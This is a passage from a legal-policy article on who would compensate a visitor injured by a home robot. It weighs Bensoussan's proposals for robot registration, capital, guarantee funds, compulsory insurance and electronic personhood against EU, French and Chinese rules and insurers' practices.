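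Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new cars to carry a recorder that stores only the moments around a collision, in anonymised form. A robot could similarly keep overwriting its log and lock it after an impact. This would record the dash down the hall but none of the teaching. To cover the teaching, the AI firm could keep dated copies of what the robot had learned instead of months of recordings from Anne's home, though even those copies might reveal something about her habits.

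### The registers that exist in 2026

No European register does what Bensoussan proposed. China has come closest, with a national scheme for humanoid robots that it launched in May 2026.

| Register | One entry for each | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| EU database under the AI Act | AI system | Provider, trade name, purpose, market status |
| EU drone registers | Operator, in most cases | Name, contact details, insurance policy where compulsory |
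| Chinese humanoid platform | Individual robot | Country, company, model, serial number |

The AI Act database would probably not help Anne's visitor. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act have to register. These are in fields such as employment, education and migration, and a robot that fetches things at home does not obviously fit. Even if the robot's software were registered, the European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the name of the system, not a list of the machines that run it, so ten thousand identical robots could share one entry. The European Commission's *Article 71* does make most of the database public, a point Bensoussan left undecided.

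The EU's drone rules are closer to Bensoussan's idea of a responsible person. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, operators must register if they fly a drone of 250 grams or more, or a lighter one that can capture personal data and is not a toy. They must put their registration number on every drone they fly. The drones themselves need registration only if their design requires certification, which ordinary consumer drones do not. Someone who finds a crashed drone can therefore give the authorities the number on it, and they can identify the operator even if the drone itself is not registered.

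The Chinese scheme gives each humanoid robot a 29-character code, with two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and seventeen for the individual robot, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). By early June, more than 100 companies had joined and over 28,000 robots had codes. The standard's rule is "no code, no market access". Guangming Daily (2026) reported that a passer-by should be able to scan the code and see the maker, model and production date, though Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) described dedicated "ID cards" as still to come.

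Xie Shaofeng, who heads the committee behind the scheme, argued that without reliable real-time data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defect after an accident. This reasoning would be familiar to Bensoussan. 周 (2026) adds in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* that the code stays with the robot for life. A service firm that replaces a key part needs authorisation, and must link the code to the robot again and retest the machine. This rule deals with physical changes better than anything in the charter, but as reported it is about parts, and a software update can alter behaviour much more than a new knee joint.

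The platform also serves partly as a black box. It logs joint wear, battery status and AI training data, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. The privacy problem Bensoussan raises may become more serious when such records go to a national platform instead of staying in the robot.

The code itself identifies the manufacturer but not an owner or user, so it doesn't provide the link to a responsible person that Bensoussan's robot civil status was meant to create. It also covers only humanoids, which Jiang describes as two-legged machines in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*. A robot lawnmower or a home robot on wheels would not get one.

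## Who would pay the victim, and must the robot be a legal person?

The visitor may be able to use a number on the robot to find a responsible person, but that person may have no money. Between 2013 and 2021, Bensoussan suggested giving the robot its own capital, creating a guarantee fund, adding a bank guarantee and making insurance compulsory. He did not explain how these measures would work together.

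### Capital, a fund and a bank guarantee

In Lexing's *Droit&robotique*, the 2013 column in which he also proposed numbering robots, Bensoussan wanted each robot to have its own assets, comparable to a company's share capital. The amount would depend on the economic and even physical harm the robot might cause. A guarantee fund could then compensate victims. He also mentioned a possible bank guarantee, as in the property business. Under such a guarantee, the bank pays if the debtor does not, then claims the money back from the debtor.

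Comparing the robot's capital to share capital makes victims seem better protected than they would be. Founders can set up the most common kinds of French company with one euro, and a company may spend whatever its shareholders put in. Bensoussan also described the robot's capital as the goods that allow it to function, which might mean little more than the machine and its equipment. To protect the visitor, the capital would have to be cash that nobody could withdraw.

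Cash reserves are also an expensive way to cover rare accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 home robots cause one serious accident a year, costing €900,000. An insurer could cover it by charging €90 per robot a year, plus its own expenses. If each robot had to hold the full €900,000 itself, the owners would have to set aside €9 billion in total. Any realistic amount of capital would therefore be much smaller than the cost of the worst harm a robot could do.

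### Insurance on the model of road accidents

By September 2015, Bensoussan had made insurance compulsory in Article 8 of the charter, which requires robots to have cover for the harm they might cause, from an insurer whose solvency is well known. The article leaves open who must buy the policy and how much it must cover. Victims could claim directly from the insurer, because article L. 124-3 of the Insurance Code already gives them that right against a liable person's insurer.

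Bensoussan proposed in 2021 that the robot's insurer should pay, and accepted a comparison with pedestrians hit by cars. In France, the Badinter law of 5 July 1985 protects these pedestrians. A pedestrian has to show that a motor vehicle was involved in the accident, but not that anybody drove badly. The driver cannot avoid liability by pleading *force majeure* or blaming a third party. The pedestrian's own carelessness does not reduce the compensation for her injuries unless it was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16, people over 70 and severely disabled people have even stronger protection.

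Other rules ensure that there is money to pay the victim. Every motor vehicle must be insured, with no limit on cover for injuries, and a national guarantee fund pays when the driver is uninsured or unknown.

Under the Badinter law, a car's driver or custodian owes the compensation and the insurer pays it on their behalf, without the car being a legal person. The law would probably not help Anne's visitor, because a collision in a hallway is hardly a traffic accident. But Parliament could pass a similar law for home robots without making them legal persons.

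### What each layer would pay

Suppose the visitor hits her head as she falls and needs care for the rest of her life. A court puts her loss at €900,000. All the figures here are invented. Bensoussan gave no order of payment, so the table is based on the assumption that the insurer pays first.

| Source | Pays | Still owed to the visitor | Who provides the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, limited to €500,000 | €500,000 | €400,000 | Whoever pays the premiums |
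| The robot's capital | €30,000 | €370,000 | Whoever put up the capital |
| Bank guarantee | €50,000 | €320,000 | The bank, which will want it back |
| Guarantee fund | €320,000 | €0 | Contributors to the fund |

The leasing company would probably pay the premiums and put up the capital, then recover both through Anne's rent. The bank could not recover its €50,000 from a robot with no money left, so it would want security from the leasing company before giving the guarantee. If 100,000 robots contributed equally to the fund, each robot's share of the cost of this accident would be €3.20.

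The result depends largely on whom the fund covers. If it helped only the victims of uninsured or unidentified robots, the visitor would be €320,000 short. She could still claim against the builder or the AI firm under the 2024 directive if the robot was defective. But if the robot's liability replaced theirs, she would bear the loss herself. Bensoussan offered no rule for such a shortfall. French motor insurance avoids it by setting no limit on cover for injuries.

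### A recommendation at odds with its preface

The white paper also recommended compulsory insurance. Bensoussan and Champion presented this as a finding from their interviews, and did not specify who would buy the cover or how much would be needed. They argued that robots pose risks because autonomy cannot be separated from responsibility. Bruno Bonnell, who led France's robotics plan and chaired the machinery association's robotics group, had said almost exactly that in his November 2015 interview.

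Bonnell also wrote the preface, in which he complained that some members of the European Parliament wanted to impose a compensation fund and make insurance compulsory for Europe's robot makers, along with other measures that would stifle innovation. Perhaps he objected only to charging the makers, but the recommendation doesn't rule out charging them.

His objection is weaker than it looks, because an accident costs as much without insurance as with it. If the liable person is uninsured and cannot pay, the victim bears the cost. Compulsory insurance becomes a serious obstacle to innovation when insurers refuse cover, or when they charge far more than the likely cost of accidents because they have no accident records.

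The white paper's example of robot insurance is a policy from a firm called Néotech Assurance. Bensoussan and Champion discussed it under liability for damage caused by robots, but the cover they listed mostly protects the robot's owner:

- repairs, reconfiguration and financial losses;
- legal assistance, including before the French data protection authority, and defence costs;
- theft, breakage, fire, explosion and water damage.

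Nothing on that list would compensate an injured visitor. The money for defence costs would pay a lawyer to contest her claim, but it would not pay for her care.

The white paper also cited article L. 124-1-1 of the Insurance Code, which treats several harmful events with the same technical cause as one event. Bensoussan and Champion thought this could allow insurers to cover everything a robot does. But the rule could also reduce what victims receive. If one faulty update made ten robots each injure a visitor, and the policy had a limit of €500,000 per event, the ten visitors might have to share that amount.

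### What will insurers cover?

Le Déaut and Sido (2016) published the record of a parliamentary hearing on robots, held on 10 December 2015, in *Les robots et la loi*. Stéphane Pénet, speaking there for the French insurers' federation, saw no particular difficulty in insuring a robot against theft or damage. He considered liability harder to insure, because insurers need to know in advance who could be liable and on what grounds. He warned that they avoid offering cover when the outcome depends on unpredictable court rulings or media pressure.

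Pénet took the autonomous car as his example. Under the Badinter law, the insurer of the person in charge of the car must compensate the victim first, whether that person is driving, reading a newspaper or watching television. The insurer can then seek reimbursement from somebody else, such as the company responsible for a faulty automated system or a defective smart road. Pénet considered the existing rules for compensating road victims perfectly compatible with autonomous cars, as long as somebody was always in charge of the car.

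He wanted changes only to make reimbursement easier: common technical standards, proof that the seller had explained the car to the buyer, and a black box that everyone could consult. He called a special liability law for robots illusory and utopian. He pointed out that if a child causes damage with a drone, the parents are liable and their ordinary liability insurance pays. Anne's household insurance might also pay for damage her robot causes, if she is liable and the policy doesn't exclude it.

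Such exclusions are spreading in the United States. Verisk, whose ISO division drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes bodily injury and property damage from a business's general liability cover, according to Carrier Management (2026). A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators to approve their use of these forms. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

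Whether these exclusions apply to robots depends on the wording. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition, which covers systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses". A lawnmower that only finds its way around a lawn does not easily fit this definition. Anne's robot might, since it responds to her voice, and an insurer could argue that its dash down the hall was a response.

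The exclusions may be a stage in the market's development. The law firm Fenwick compares them with those for cyber risk, which insurers first excluded from general policies and then covered separately. The insurer Chubb's French guide, *Souscrire à une assurance à l’ère de l’IA*, describes AI mainly as changing risks that policies already cover, including civil liability.

Insurance made for robots exists, but some of it still resembles the Néotech policy. According to Life Insurance International, the insurer Zurich and the insurance technology firm YAS offer businesses in Hong Kong cover for robot repairs and for the deductibles on related policies. YAS also markets an extra layer of protection for a fleet of 100 security robots. On its sales page, *Robotics & autonomous systems*, YAS argues that one bad update can disable a whole fleet, and that insurance designed for mechanical failure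 leaves coverage open to dispute when a robot chooses a harmful path.

A duty to insure could therefore keep robots off the market if nobody will sell the policy. The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies warned of this in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It recommended compulsory insurance only for frequent or severe risks that the people responsible could not afford to cover on their own. Where insurers hesitate, it suggested capping liability or accepting another form of financial security, which could include a bank guarantee like Bensoussan's.

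France already has a partial remedy for motorists whom insurers turn away. A public body, the Bureau central de tarification, can set a premium and make an insurer accept them. A compulsory scheme for robots would probably need something similar.

### Would a robot person add anything?

One real advantage of the company model for victims is that a company's money is separate from its shareholders'. If Anne's robot owned its capital and the leasing company went bankrupt, the leasing company's creditors could not take that capital, and the visitor could still claim it. The robot would also remain the defendant if the leasing company sold it.

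Insurance already provides much of this protection. Under article L. 124-3, the insurer may not pay anyone else the money it owes until the victim has been compensated, so the leasing company's other creditors cannot take it. A robot would also differ from a company in how it raised money. Investors fund a company in the hope of profit, but the leasing company would have little reason to give its robot more than the legal minimum.

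Champion raised the company model at the 2015 hearing. Le Déaut, who chaired the session, concluded that most speakers did not want robots to have legal personality, although the question of who should be liable still needed an answer.

The European Parliament (2017) treated insurance, funds and personality as separate options for the Commission to study. Producers or owners might have to insure certain categories of robot. Motor insurance covers human acts and failures, but robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. A fund would pay for uninsured damage. It could serve all autonomous robots or one category, and could be financed by a single fee when a robot goes on the market or by regular contributions. These options are much more precise about who would pay into the fund than Bensoussan's 2013 plan.

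Parliament also considered limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund or bought insurance jointly. That could recreate the visitor's €320,000 shortfall. But Parliament insisted that, except for property damage, victims should not recover less just because a robot had caused the harm, so it probably meant the limit for property damage.

"Electronic persons" came last on the list. Parliament thought responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being. But when Bensoussan discussed the draft in Planète Robots in 2016, he called electronic personality its most innovative contribution and did not discuss insurance or the fund.

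On the day of the vote, Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, objected even to the more modest idea of requiring all robot producers to buy insurance, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017).

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies made the most direct case against treating robots as legal persons. It imagined a fully autonomous car that was liable for its own accidents. Somebody would still have to pay the car's insurance premiums or give it assets. If that money fell short, victims would try to sue whoever benefited from the car, and if it covered the same compensation as existing law, the car's legal personality would be a formality. The same reasoning applies to the table above, where all the money comes from people or companies.

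Bensoussan could reply that, without the robot person, the visitor might have nobody to sue if Anne's robot was not defective and a court decided that she had lost control of it. The expert group's solution was to make the operator strictly liable. The operator is whoever controls the risk and benefits from the machine, which could be the user or a company that continuously runs and updates the system, depending on which has more control.

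But the group wanted this rule mainly for machines that could do serious harm in public spaces, such as delivery robots, and thought it generally unsuitable for smart home appliances, so it might not cover Anne's visitor. Extending the rule to heavy or fast home robots would fix this without creating a new kind of legal person.

The European Parliament took a similar approach in October 2020. Its summary, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), reports that the resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. As CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* explains, operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for harm to life, health or property. They would also have to carry insurance, and compensation for death or injury would be capped at €2 million. Parliament now considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary.

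If Anne's robot counted as high-risk, the operator's insurance would have to cover a claim of that size, and the visitor could receive her full €900,000. A victim with a €3 million loss could recover only €2 million under these rules. The Commission did not take up this plan. Its 2022 proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, included neither strict liability for operators nor compulsory insurance. No EU law yet requires robots in general to have liability cover.

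In June 2021, Bensoussan nevertheless told Rozenfeld that robots would inevitably have the equivalent of an independent legal personality within ten years. More than half of that time has passed, and under the 2024 directive the liable parties are still people and companies. His forecast is hard to test because he had just described legal personality, electronic personality and a "new law" as more or less the same thing. By that definition, a compulsory insurance law passed before June 2031 might prove him right even if robots were still legally things.
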